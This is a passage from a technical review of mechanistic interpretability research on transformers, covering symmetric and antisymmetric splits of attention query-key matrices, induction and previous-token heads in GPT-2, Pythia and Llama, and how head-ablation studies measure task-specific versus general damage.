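Arora and colleagues use another normalisation, $f\Delta_{\text{target}}/\Delta_{\text{general}}$, which is the fraction of the overall gap that comes from the target tokens. It averages 82% across their comparisons, but it can exceed 100% when the other tokens change in the opposite direction. For example, RWKV, another of their alternatives to the transformer, predicts other tokens slightly better than the transformer of similar size. Applying the formula to RWKV's rounded perplexities gives about 112%, but the paper reports 100%.

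Subtraction has its own weakness, because the same disruption can raise the loss more on some tokens than on others. Suppose the intact model gives the correct token a probability of 0.81 and spreads the rest evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary. An ablation that shrinks all differences between logits by a fifth would lower this probability to 0.27, raising the loss by 1.1 nats. If the model instead gave every token the same probability, the ablation would not change the loss. A general drop in confidence can therefore look like selective damage to induction, because the intact model is so confident on that task.

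A better control is a set of tokens that the intact model predicts just as confidently without induction, such as the endings of common words that have not appeared earlier in the text. If $C$ is such a set, the matched measure is

$$S_{\text{matched}} = \Delta_{\text{target}} - \Delta_C.$$

If the edit to head 5.1 raised the loss on $C$ by 1.2 nats, only 0.36 of the 1.56 nats would be specific to induction. This is unlikely because the general effect is only 0.02 nats. If easy tokens like those in $C$ make up a fifth of ordinary text, their mean loss rose by at most 0.1 nats, unless a fall in loss on other tokens offset a larger rise.

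## Splitting the query-key matrix: general cost and induction cost

Li's edit to head 5.1 was part of a sweep of GPT-2 small. In his July 2026 preprint, he took each of the model's 144 heads in turn, replaced its QK matrix $M$ with either the symmetric part $M_S$ or the antisymmetric part $M_A$, and measured the general loss on held-out text. He also measured the induction loss after removing $M_A$. Removing $M_A$ from any single head barely raised the general loss, but for one head it noticeably raised the induction loss.

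### One head at a time in GPT-2 small

| Part kept | Part removed | General effects summed over 144 heads (nats) | Mean per head (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_A$ | $M_S$ | 2.60 | 0.018 |
| $M_S$ | $M_A$ | 0.39 | 0.003 |

The preprint's subscripts indicate which part is kept, so its figure of 2.60 for "anti" is the effect of removing the *symmetric* part. By this measure, the symmetric part matters 6.7 times as much as the antisymmetric part.

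Part of the reason is probably that $M_A$ gives a score of zero between identical vectors, so a head with only $M_A$ left can't easily attend to earlier copies of the current token. In GPT-2 small, the heads that attend most to such copies tend to have the smallest antisymmetric shares (a rank correlation of −0.59).

Size may be another part of the explanation. Jamil and Kapadia found that in the GPT-2 models the norm of a head's antisymmetric scores is typically less than 0.7 times that of its symmetric scores. The antisymmetric part then holds less than a third of the squared norm, so removing the symmetric part usually removes more. The 6.7 is not adjusted for this difference.

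Removing $M_A$ from any one head raises general loss by at most 0.02 nats. The total increase is 0.39 nats, so at least 20 or so heads must contribute to it. In contrast, the increase in induction loss comes almost entirely from head 5.1, where the loss rises by 1.56 nats. The next-largest increase is 0.1 nats, or about 50%, on the previous-token head 4.11.

The other two well-known induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, rank seventh and eighth, with effects of about 0.03 nats. Heads 6.7, 3.0 and 8.5 rank above them, so the top five include two members of the known circuit. Li calculates a 1.4% probability of this happening by chance. These results don't establish that induction heads in general need their antisymmetric part. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 may still need theirs, because head 5.1 was intact when Li edited them and may have compensated.

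Li also looked for a property of the weights that would predict which heads need $M_A$. Besides the antisymmetric share, he used the eigenvalues $\lambda_r$ of $M$. These are real for a symmetric matrix and imaginary for an antisymmetric one, so their imaginary fraction is another measure of how directional a head is:

$$D = \frac{\sum_r |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}.$$

None of the measures he tried, including the plain norm of $M_A$, correlated with the ablation effect much beyond 0.1 in either direction. In a regression, the antisymmetric share explained 0.1% of the variation in effects. Adding $D$ raised this only to 2.8%, and the coefficient on $D$ had the wrong sign.

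This result is weaker than it sounds because most of the 144 effects are close to zero, and a rank correlation gives the order of these heads as much weight as the order of the few that matter. It does show that nobody should use these measures to estimate the effect of an ablation. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses a spectral measure more cautiously. That measure is computed from the heads' outputs rather than from $M$, and Xu uses it only to identify heads that do sustained work of some kind. Xu then examines where heads attend on the specific task.

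### All heads at once in GPT-2 Large

Jamil and Kapadia removed each part from all 720 heads of GPT-2 Large together. They split every head's table of scores while the model ran on WikiText-2, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity rose from 14.1 to 985 without the antisymmetric part and to 12,034 without the symmetric part. They describe the second result as about 12 times worse, but the comparison looks very different in nats:

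$$\ln\frac{985}{14.11} = 4.25, \qquad \ln\frac{12{,}034}{14.11} = 6.75.$$

The symmetric part matters 1.6 times as much, not 12 times.

Perplexity exaggerates differences between large effects in any ablation study. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tests a small Qwen model that has both ordinary attention layers and linear attention layers, which need less compute. Removing the ordinary layers multiplies perplexity by 82, and removing the linear layers multiplies it by 35,200, a ratio of 429 to 1. Loss rises by 4.41 and 10.47 nats respectively, a ratio of 2.4 to 1.

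Jamil and Kapadia also tried milder cuts, which kept only the strongest few modes of one part and left the other part whole.

| Modes kept in the part that is cut | Effect of cutting the antisymmetric part (nats) | Effect of cutting the symmetric part (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 6.75 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 3.57 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.83 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 2.4 |

The symmetric part matters more in every row, as it did in Li's sweep, but the size of the advantage depends on how many modes are kept. When four modes are kept, the ratio is high partly because the antisymmetric scores have few strong modes, so four preserve most of them. When none are kept, a ceiling on the loss probably lowers the ratio. A model without its symmetric scores has a loss of 9.40 nats, already close to the 10.82 it would get by guessing evenly over the whole vocabulary.

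If single-head effects added up, removing $M_A$ from every head of GPT-2 small would raise the loss by 0.39 nats. The corresponding cut to GPT-2 Large raised it by 4.25 nats, about eleven times as much. For the symmetric part, the all-head effect was only 2.6 times Li's sum of single-head effects. These ratios compare different models on different texts, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from cutting all the heads together.

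The comparison is cleaner in the standard 125-million-parameter model, whose layers Jamil and Kapadia simplified first one at a time and then all together. Simplifying the worst single layer raised perplexity by 12.9%, or 0.12 nats of loss, and simplifying either of the last two raised it by at most 1.7%. Even if each of the first ten layers had been as bad as the worst, the twelve single-layer increases would add up to only 1.25 nats. Simplifying all twelve together raised perplexity from 29.6 to 168.4, an increase of 1.74 nats.

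When only one head or layer changes, the others still receive almost normal inputs and can sometimes provide the same information. A joint cut damages those other heads and layers too, and each layer also receives input from the damaged layers below it. Li's sum of 0.39 nats is therefore useful for comparing the two parts under single-head cuts, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing the antisymmetric part from the whole model.

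The two studies also treat GPT-2's query and key biases differently. Li leaves the biases alone, whereas the scores in a running model include them. The biases add two terms to each score: $c_j$, which raises some keys relative to others, and $d_i$, which depends only on the query position and so cancels in the softmax. Splitting the table of scores mixes these terms, adding $(c_j + d_j)/2$ to the score for key $j$ in the symmetric part and $(c_j - d_j)/2$ in the antisymmetric part. As a result, $d$ affects where the head attends, which it does not in the intact model. If Jamil and Kapadia split the scores with biases included, some of the damage they measured may come from these altered bias terms and not from the missing part of $M$.

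Models don't have to depend more on symmetric scores. Jamil and Kapadia trained another model of the same size whose scores consist of an antisymmetric part minus a positive number for each token. That number affects only how strongly the token attends to itself. Removing the antisymmetric part raised perplexity from 35.0 to 699, a loss increase of 3.0 nats, while removing the per-token numbers raised it to 81, an increase of 0.84 nats. But this model has no symmetric scores between different tokens, so it had to use the antisymmetric part for nearly everything, and it predicted text noticeably worse than a standard transformer. The result reflects training under that constraint and doesn't show how GPT-2 uses symmetric and antisymmetric scores.

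### What an ideal induction head would lose

We can work out on paper what each cut should do to a perfect induction head. Let the residual stream have one direction $e_a$ for "the current token is $a$" and a separate direction $p_a$ for "the previous token was $a$". The head matches its current token with each key's previous token, so

$$M = s\sum_a e_a p_a^T,$$

and the score from position $i$ to position $j$ is $s$ if the token at $i$ equals the token just before $j$, and zero otherwise. The transpose $M^T$ makes the reverse match, giving $s$ if the token just before $i$ equals the token at $j$.

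Take a block of $T$ different tokens, repeat it, and let $i$ be a position inside the second copy. One visible position satisfies the first condition and two satisfy the second.

| Position | Token there | Score from $M$ | From $M_S$ | From $M_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i+1-T$ | the correct next token | $s$ | $s/2$ | $s/2$ |
| $i-1$ | the token before the current one | 0 | $s/2$ | $-s/2$ |
| $i-1-T$ | the same token, in the first copy | 0 | $s/2$ | $-s/2$ |
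| all others | various | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $M_S$ alone, the head can't distinguish the next token from the previous one. With $M_A$ alone, it still scores the right position higher, but the score is halved.

For a block of 50 tokens, a head at position 75 should attend to position 26. If the score $s$ is 10, the attention on position 26 with only $M_S$ is

$$\frac{e^5}{3e^5 + 72} = 0.29,$$

because three positions share the score of 5 and the other 72 have a score of zero. The same calculation for the other cases gives the following weights.

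| Attention on | Intact | Only $M_S$ | Only $M_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 26 (correct) | 0.997 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Positions 24 and 74 together | under 0.001 | 0.57 | under 0.001 |
| The other 72 positions | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

The errors differ in kind as well as size. With $M_A$ alone, the misplaced attention spreads over 72 positions, each getting less than 0.5%. With $M_S$ alone, most of it goes to two positions that hold the *same* wrong token, so the head writes about twice as much evidence for the previous token as for the next one. If head 5.1 works like this, losing $M_A$ should make it push the model towards predicting the token just before the current one. This could be tested by checking which wrong tokens become more likely in the edited model.

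With $M_S$ alone, the three positions tie however large the scores are, so the correct one can never get more than a third of the attention. Multiplying each part by $\sqrt 2$, which restores the norm of the original $M$, raises the attention on the correct position to 0.33 with $M_S$ and 0.94 with $M_A$. In this ideal head, nearly all the damage from removing $M_A$ comes from losing the direction of the match, while most of the damage from removing $M_S$ comes from the smaller scores.

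For induction, $M_A$ should therefore matter more than $M_S$, the reverse of the order for general text. Li's induction results cover only the removal of $M_A$. The large effect on head 5.1 fits the calculation, but it does not show whether removing $M_S$ from that head would have had a larger or smaller effect.

### Why real induction heads look mostly symmetric

The ideal head divides its squared norm equally between the two parts, giving an antisymmetric share of 0.707. Real induction heads in GPT-2 small tend to have lower shares, low enough that Li describes the heads as content-like, meaning that they mostly match similar vectors.

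*The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) uses a symmetry score equal to 1 minus twice the square of the antisymmetric share, so an even split scores 0 and a symmetric matrix scores 1. The median score is 0.14 in GPT-Neo-1.3B, which predicts the next token, and 0.77 in BERT-tiny, which reads text in both directions. These medians correspond to antisymmetric shares of 0.66 and 0.34. A typical next-token model is therefore close to an even split but leans slightly towards symmetry.

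Li's explanation for the induction heads is that a previous-token head has already moved information into their keys. An induction head then only has to check whether a token in the query is the same as a token in the key, and sameness is symmetric.

This seems right about the circuit but incomplete about the matrix. In the ideal head, $e_a^T M p_b$ equals $s$ when $a$ and $b$ are the same token and zero otherwise, so the match between tokens through the previous-token head is symmetric. $M$ itself is still one-way, because $e_a$ and $p_a$ are different directions. Olsson and colleagues accounted for this in their work on small models by tracking the sum of the eigenvalues of the matrix that links tokens through an ideal previous-token head, rather than those of $M$ alone.

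A head can also have symmetric weights that don't contribute to induction. Suppose we add to the ideal $M$ a symmetric matrix of equal norm that acts on directions absent from the test text. The antisymmetric share falls from 0.707 to 0.5, but every score on the test stays the same, and removing $M_A$ does as much damage as before. This may explain how head 5.1 can belong to a class of mostly symmetric heads and still depend on its antisymmetric part, and why the share doesn't predict the effect.

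Li's check with the K-composition statistic ranked head 4.11 first for GPT-2 small's three best-known induction heads. In Pythia-410M, the same check ranked the previous-token head 5.2 first for induction heads 8.6, 10.9 and 11.14, out of 128, 160 and 176 earlier heads respectively. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* independently finds that 4.11 ranks first for all five heads it counts as induction heads in GPT-2 small. This confirms Li's calculation, though with the same statistic on the same weights.

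Ranking first is much stronger evidence than scoring above chance. If the directions of the two heads were random, the squared statistic would average $1/768$ in GPT-2 small. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that 55% of the model's pairs of heads score more than two standard deviations above this level, so high scores are common. Another useful control would be to check how 4.11 ranks for heads unrelated to induction, because a head that writes to widely read directions could rank high for all heads.

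To find out how much a particular text uses the connection, one can separate the earlier head's output $w$ from the rest of the stream $\bar{x}$ at both positions and expand the later head's score:

$$x_i^T M x_j = \bar{x}_i^T M \bar{x}_j + \bar{x}_i^T M w_j + w_i^T M \bar{x}_j + w_i^T M w_j.$$

The second term is K-composition, and the third is Q-composition, where the earlier head contributes to the query. Computing these terms on real inputs shows how much each one adds to the score. *Induction in Both Directions* uses a similar breakdown for masked language models, after converting them to versions without normalisation so that the residual stream splits exactly into its components.

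Li also uses evidence from Pythia's training checkpoints. In both Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the head that would become the previous-token head increased its attention to the preceding position from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Induction and the K-composition link both appeared between about 1 and 4 billion tokens of training. The link therefore seems to be part of the circuit rather than an accident of the final weights, although the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether induction or the link came first.

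### Removing the phase in RoPE models

In models with RoPE, the directional part of a head's scores lies in the imaginary parts $\mathrm{Im}(M_t)$. Li set these to zero in every head of three models, one head at a time, and measured the induction loss. The table shows the head with the largest effect in each model.

| Model | Head | Rank by previous-token attention | Induction loss before and after (nats) | Effect (nats) |
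|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 5.2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 → 2.24 | 1.72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 → 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 → 0.91 | 0.61 |

In Pythia-410M, the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 0.59 to 0.11. In each model, between 92% and 99% of the heads changed the induction loss by less than 0.01 nats. The damage is as concentrated as in GPT-2 small, but it comes from ablating the previous-token head rather than an induction head. Head 5.2 also ranked first for K-composition with Pythia-410M's induction heads, so an ablation and a calculation from the weights identify the same head.

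Work on how RoPE heads attend at a fixed distance helps to explain this. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied such heads in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Before rotation, the queries of such a head point in nearly the same direction for every token, and so do its keys. The score then depends almost entirely on the offset $\Delta$. Each rotating pair of coordinates contributes a wave with an amplitude $A_t$ and a phase $\varphi_t$ that hardly vary between tokens:

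$$\text{score}(\Delta) \approx \sum_t A_t\cos(\Delta\theta_t - \varphi_t) = \sum_t A_t\big[\cos\varphi_t\cos(\Delta\theta_t) + \sin\varphi_t\sin(\Delta\theta_t)\big].$$

If every phase is $\varphi_t = -\theta_t$, all the waves peak at $\Delta = -1$ and the head attends to the previous token. Zeroing the imaginary parts removes the sine terms, which lowers each pair's contribution to the previous token's score from $A_t$ to $A_t\cos^2\theta_t$ and leaves its contribution to the current token's score at $A_t\cos\theta_t$. In standard RoPE no pair turns by more than one radian per position, so $\cos\theta_t$ lies between 0.54 and 1, and the current token ends up with the higher score.

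For the fastest pair, the ablation turns the previous token's lead of 0.46 into a deficit of 0.25, in units of $A_t$. For a pair that turns by only 0.01 radians, both gaps are about 0.00005. A head therefore relies on fast rotation to select the previous token, and the ablation disrupts that rotation. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that high and medium frequencies produce the peaks. Li's measurements are also consistent with this, since the average score of head 5.2 has a clear peak at the previous token that flattens after the ablation.

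Cheng and colleagues also found that these attention patterns persist on randomly generated prompts. A previous-token head therefore probably attends to the same place on random tokens as in ordinary prose, which gives some support to the induction test.

GPT-2 can produce previous-token attention in another way, because it adds a vector for each position to the residual stream. A head can match the vectors of neighbouring positions, and this match can be symmetric, so that the next position scores as high as the previous one but the mask blocks it. According to Li, models with learned position vectors end up using this method. This would explain why removing $M_A$ from head 4.11 raised the induction loss by only about 0.1 nats, while removing the phase from Pythia's head 5.2 raised it by 1.72.

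The eigenvalue measure $D$ shows the same contrast between models. In the three RoPE models, the five strongest previous-token heads have a median $D$ between the 79th and 89th percentiles of their model. In the four models without RoPE, the medians lie between the 14th and 26th percentiles. Yet heads 5.2 and 14.26 have a $D$ of 0.61, almost exactly that of a random matrix. Training has mostly moved the other heads in these models below that level, to medians of 0.40 to 0.45. The most important head for a task can therefore have a weight measure close to the random value.

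A high $D$ helps identify previous-token heads in RoPE models, but it doesn't predict how much damage ablating them will do. Most other strong previous-token heads had effects close to zero, while a few weak ones had effects of up to 0.17 nats. Li suggests that several heads contribute to the same function. The strong heads might instead serve some purpose other than induction.

The top previous-token head in Llama-3-8B, for example, had no large effect. Li attributes this to the head being in the first layer, too early to feed induction. That explanation can't hold for every model, because the two-layer models in which Olsson and colleagues studied induction have their previous-token heads in the first layer. It could still hold for larger models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* finds that heads in GPT-2's first layer mostly write in directions that heads in the next seven layers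 do not read from, but it does not cover Llama.

Path patching could settle the question. It changes the signal along a single connection, such as the one from head 5.2 to the keys of head 8.6, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If the induction loss rose as much as it did under Li's edit, that connection would account for the damage. Li lists this as future work, so for now the evidence linking his ablations to the induction heads comes from the weights. He reports only the induction loss for the phase ablations, so the contrast between a negligible general effect and a large targeted one is established for $M_A$ in GPT-2 small, but not for the phase in RoPE models.

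As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the single-head cuts. Jamil and Kapadia's results agree with Li's on which part matters more for general text, but they cut all heads at once and did not test induction. Tiwari and colleagues propose keeping only the symmetric or only the antisymmetric part in vision-language models to find out which contributes to hallucinated objects, but this has little bearing on copying. The result for head 5.1 would be easy to check because GPT-2 small is public, Li has released his code, and the test needs only one edited matrix and a set of repeated random sequences.

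## Whole-head ablations compared on general text and on tasks

Li removed one part of a head at a time. Most experiments on larger models remove the whole output of a group of heads, then test the model on tasks such as answering questions or solving arithmetic problems. These experiments consistently show that a few heads can be essential for one task while contributing little to scores on other benchmarks. Very few of them measure loss on ordinary text, so it is harder to say whether those heads also matter for ordinary text.

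### Removing most of the heads in OPT-66B

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022, *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*) studied OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 4,608 heads. They measured its accuracy on 14 question-answering and reasoning tasks, using prompts with no solved examples (*zero-shot*) or with one or five (*few-shot*).

Removing every head separately would have taken 4,608 evaluations per task, so Bansal and colleagues estimated each head's importance from a gradient. If $a$ is the head's output, zeroing it changes the loss by approximately

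$$L(0) - L(a) \approx -a^T \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

They averaged the absolute value of this product over examples, which scores all heads in a single forward and backward pass over the data. Because of the absolute value, a head that helps on half the examples and hurts on the other half gets a high score, even if removing it would not change the mean loss.

They then zeroed heads in order of importance, starting with the least important 10%. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. On two of the 14 tasks, OPT-66B's zero-shot accuracy was higher after the 70% cut than before it. By contrast, the performance of the translation models that Michel and colleagues pruned in 2019 collapsed unless a majority of heads remained.

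The important heads were largely the same across tasks. For two pairs of tasks, the top 30% of heads overlapped by 71% and 76%, compared with the 30% expected by chance. But a ranking averaged over all 14 tasks worked less well on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA is the closest of these tests to ordinary next-token prediction, which hints that heads that matter little for answering questions may still help a model predict text.

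Bansal and colleagues also asked whether the important heads were induction heads. They added up all heads' prefix-matching scores and tracked how much of the total remained as they pruned heads. The total fell slowly until about 40% of the heads were gone and steeply after that, so the least important heads did little prefix matching. This suggests that the important heads and the induction heads partly overlap. However, accuracy held up until 70% of the heads were gone, well after the steep fall began, so the overlap doesn't show that the tasks depend on induction.

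### Removing the induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the induction heads themselves. They used Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked the heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama) with their means over English sentences from an unrelated dataset. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

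In the main tests, the model has to label short sequences as "Foo" or "Bar". In one task, "X H X H" is Foo because it repeats a pair of letters, while "Z E W F" is Bar. The labels are meaningless, so the model can only learn the rule from the examples in the prompt. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy on this task with ten examples.

| Model | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random |
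|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |

Removing about ten heads cost Llama 31.6 points, compared with 5.4 for random heads.

For ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much the model gained from examples (ten-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy). On a task of detecting subjective sentences, removing 1% of Llama's heads reduced this gain by 63.8% when the heads were induction heads, but by only 11.8% when they were chosen at random. On every task but one, removing Llama's induction heads reduced ten-shot accuracy more than zero-shot accuracy, while removing random heads did not show this pattern. Zero-shot accuracy therefore acts as a rough control for general damage, although it measures performance on the same task, not how well the model predicts text.

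Crosbie and Shutova also used attention knockout to test whether the damage came specifically from losing the induction pattern. They left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. In the letter tasks, they blocked attention only to labels, colons and line breaks. Applying this knockout to the top 1% of Llama's heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task by 26.0 points, compared with 31.6 points when the heads were removed entirely.

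In InternLM2-20B, knockout did more damage than removal. With 3% of heads affected, accuracy fell to 61.2 after knockout and 72.5 after removal. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend on their usual attention patterns. Another possible explanation is spoofing, in which a head whose attention has moved to other tokens may write misleading information, while a removed head would write a constant.

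### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt dispute the conclusion that induction heads drive few-shot learning. In seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, they compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task shown in the prompt.

1. Average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the same task, such as giving the opposite of a word.
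2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

Yin and Steinhardt averaged this rise over 26 tasks to get each head's score, and reserved other tasks for the ablations. When they took the top 2% of heads by each score, the two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five.

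Function-vector heads in most models rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads rank about as high for function vectors. Training may explain this overlap. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appear around step 16,000, many of which had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that some heads later replace, though they also consider that these heads may continue to do both.

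This correlation makes a simple ablation hard to interpret. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, so the top 2% is about 20 heads and the top 10% is about 102. Ablating the top 2% of heads for induction spares a function-vector head at the 93rd percentile, but ablating the top 10% removes it as an "induction head". As Yin and Steinhardt removed more heads, up to 20% of the model's total, the effects of the two ablations converged.

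They therefore repeated the ablations with *exclusion*, sparing the top 2% of heads of the other type and ablating the next heads on the list instead. In the seven models without overlap, exclusion affects only ablations of more than 2% of heads.

To see what exclusion measures, suppose that heads with only a high induction score contribute 1 point of accuracy, heads with only a high function-vector score contribute 10, and heads with both contribute 8, and that these effects are additive.

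| | Loss from removing induction heads | Loss from removing function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| Without exclusion | 9 | 18 |
| With exclusion | 1 | 10 |

Excluding the shared heads removes their 8 points from both results. This isolates what each type contributes alone, but it does not show whether the shared heads help by copying or by encoding the task.

With exclusion, which type of head looks more important depends on the metric. In the larger models, ablating function-vector heads had more effect on few-shot accuracy, while ablating induction heads had more effect on the token-loss difference. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. The few-shot results also held when Yin and Steinhardt replaced head outputs with zeros or with another head's output instead of the mean.

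One reason for caution is that each type of head came out ahead on the metric that most resembled its selection test. Function-vector heads were chosen for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, and induction heads for their attention on repeated text. Using separate tasks for selection and evaluation prevents the same prompts from counting twice, but it doesn't remove this advantage. A fairer comparison would also select induction heads by their causal effect, for example on the induction loss.

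The tasks also differ. In Crosbie and Shutova's Foo and Bar tasks, the correct label is in the prompt, so a head can help by attending to it and copying it, whereas in Yin and Steinhardt's tasks the model has to work out an answer that is not in the prompt. Induction heads could well be essential for the first kind of task and nearly irrelevant for the second.

### Damage that the token-loss difference misses

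Neither of Yin and Steinhardt's metrics measures general loss. The token-loss difference leaves out damage that is the same early and late in a text. Suppose the two ablations have the following effects.

| Heads removed | Rise in loss at token 50 (nats) | Rise at token 500 (nats) | Reduction in the benefit of context (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Induction heads | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

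By the token-loss difference, only the induction heads matter, even though removing the function-vector heads does more damage at both positions.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) repeated Yin and Steinhardt's comparison in three models: a standard baseline, one that gained layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. All three showed the same split between the two metrics.

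The paper also reports the effect at each position in the text. At early positions after the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads damaged predictions more than removing induction heads. The damage from removing function-vector heads then largely levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. In the grown and looped models, removing induction heads eventually did more damage.

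This is some of the most direct evidence on whether heads that matter for a task also matter for ordinary text. Removing function-vector heads makes early predictions worse, so these heads evidently matter for both, at least in these models. Removing them has only a small effect on the token-loss difference, partly because that measure subtracts one loss from another.

### Finding five heads with 100 evaluations

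*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* ablates fewer heads and tests more practical skills. The researchers searched each of six Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, for the five heads that matter most for a skill. Zeroing each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads separately would take 1,024 evaluations. Choosing five heads one at a time, with a new search for each, would take 5,120. Their method needed 100 to 200 for the main results.

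In each evaluation, they zeroed a different random set of heads and measured accuracy on a sample of problems. To find the heads for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, they ran 100 evaluations and removed 2% of the heads in each one. Each evaluation therefore removed about 20 heads, and each head was missing from about two evaluations. A regression then estimated how much each head contributed to the drops:

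$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2m}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|.$$

Here $m$ is the number of evaluations, $y$ lists the accuracies, and $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy. $\Phi$ has a 1 wherever an evaluation removed a head and a 0 elsewhere, and $x_j$ is the estimated effect of removing head $j$. With 1,024 unknowns and 100 measurements, many solutions would fit the data. The last term penalises every nonzero effect, so the regression favours solutions that involve few heads. This works well if only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

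The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the researchers zeroed the five heads they had found. GSM8K tests school mathematics and MBPP tests writing short Python programs.

| Model | Task | Change on the task | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | −40.6 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MBPP | −34.9 | −3.7 |
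| Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K | −23.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MBPP | −36.0 | −2.2 |

The 14-billion-parameter model lost all ability to solve the programming problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6% and general benchmark scores by about 1%. Zeroing the mathematics heads therefore lowered general scores no more than zeroing random heads did.

The exact list of five heads is not very reliable. With 100 evaluations, the method recovered on average only a third of the top five found by testing each head alone. The researchers explain that two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, account for most of the effect, and the order of the others is mostly noise. Removing just those two lowers GSM8K accuracy by about 35%. Nikankin and colleagues had already identified both heads in a 2024 study of arithmetic, where one mostly attends to the first number in a sum and the other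 to the second. The method found them without using that information, which is good evidence that it works.

The five heads are necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary tests, the model did badly when the researchers kept only the heads for a task and removed most of the others.

### What the general score leaves out

The general score is the mean accuracy on four benchmarks. HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a text, ARC Challenge has science questions, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The study does not report held-out loss, which could easily rise without changing accuracy on these benchmarks.

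In a multiple-choice test, the model typically picks the option with the highest probability. Suppose four options have log-probabilities of −8, −10, −11 and −12, and an ablation lowers each of them by 2. The model still makes the same choice, so its accuracy does not change, but its loss on the text of the correct answer rises by 2 nats. An ablation affects accuracy only if it changes the options' log-probabilities by different amounts, and by enough to change which option ranks first.

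Averaging can also hide damage to a single benchmark. Removing the five programming heads from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the general score by 3.7 points. MMLU fell by 0.6 points and ARC Challenge by 1.0, but HellaSwag fell by 9.1, from 80.4 to 71.3. Removing the rhyming heads produced the same pattern, with HellaSwag falling by 9.9 points. These drops varied a lot between runs, but they give some reason to doubt that the removed heads matter only for programming or rhyming, because HellaSwag is the benchmark most like ordinary text prediction.

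MMLU is a particularly poor guide to general damage. Removing head 1.31 from Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K from 78.5 to 1.3 and HellaSwag from 79.3 to 31.5, close to the 25 expected from guessing, yet MMLU fell by only 0.2 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing one head in the first layer lowered MMLU from 60.4 to 23.7, slightly below chance, while HellaSwag fell by only 1.5 points and GSM8K by 1.3. The researchers suggest that this head supports the format of multiple-choice knowledge questions more than any particular knowledge.

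Researchers disagree on what MMLU measures. It is part of the general score here, but *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) includes it in a composite score for in-context learning and uses that score to compare removing induction heads with removing random ones. The same fall in MMLU would count as collateral damage in one study and as the targeted effect in the other.

Head 1.31 is one of several "universal heads" whose removal damages many skills together. The regression sometimes selected such heads, and the researchers filtered them out before reporting the results for each task. This is reasonable if the aim is to find specialised heads, but it partly explains why the general effects in the table are small. Those small effects are therefore not evidence that the heads most important for mathematics are generally unimportant for other text.

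The task scores may instead exaggerate the damage, because a GSM8K answer is usually right only if every step is right. On eight-step problems, a model that gets each step right 97.0% of the time solves about 78%, but at 88.6% per step it solves only 38%. A modest loss of reliability at each step could therefore produce the whole drop in Llama-3.1-8B. But ablating the same heads also lowered accuracy on simple arithmetic questions, where errors have much less chance to accumulate, from 85.3% to 25.1%, so the damage to arithmetic is real even if GSM8K overstates the contrast with the general score.

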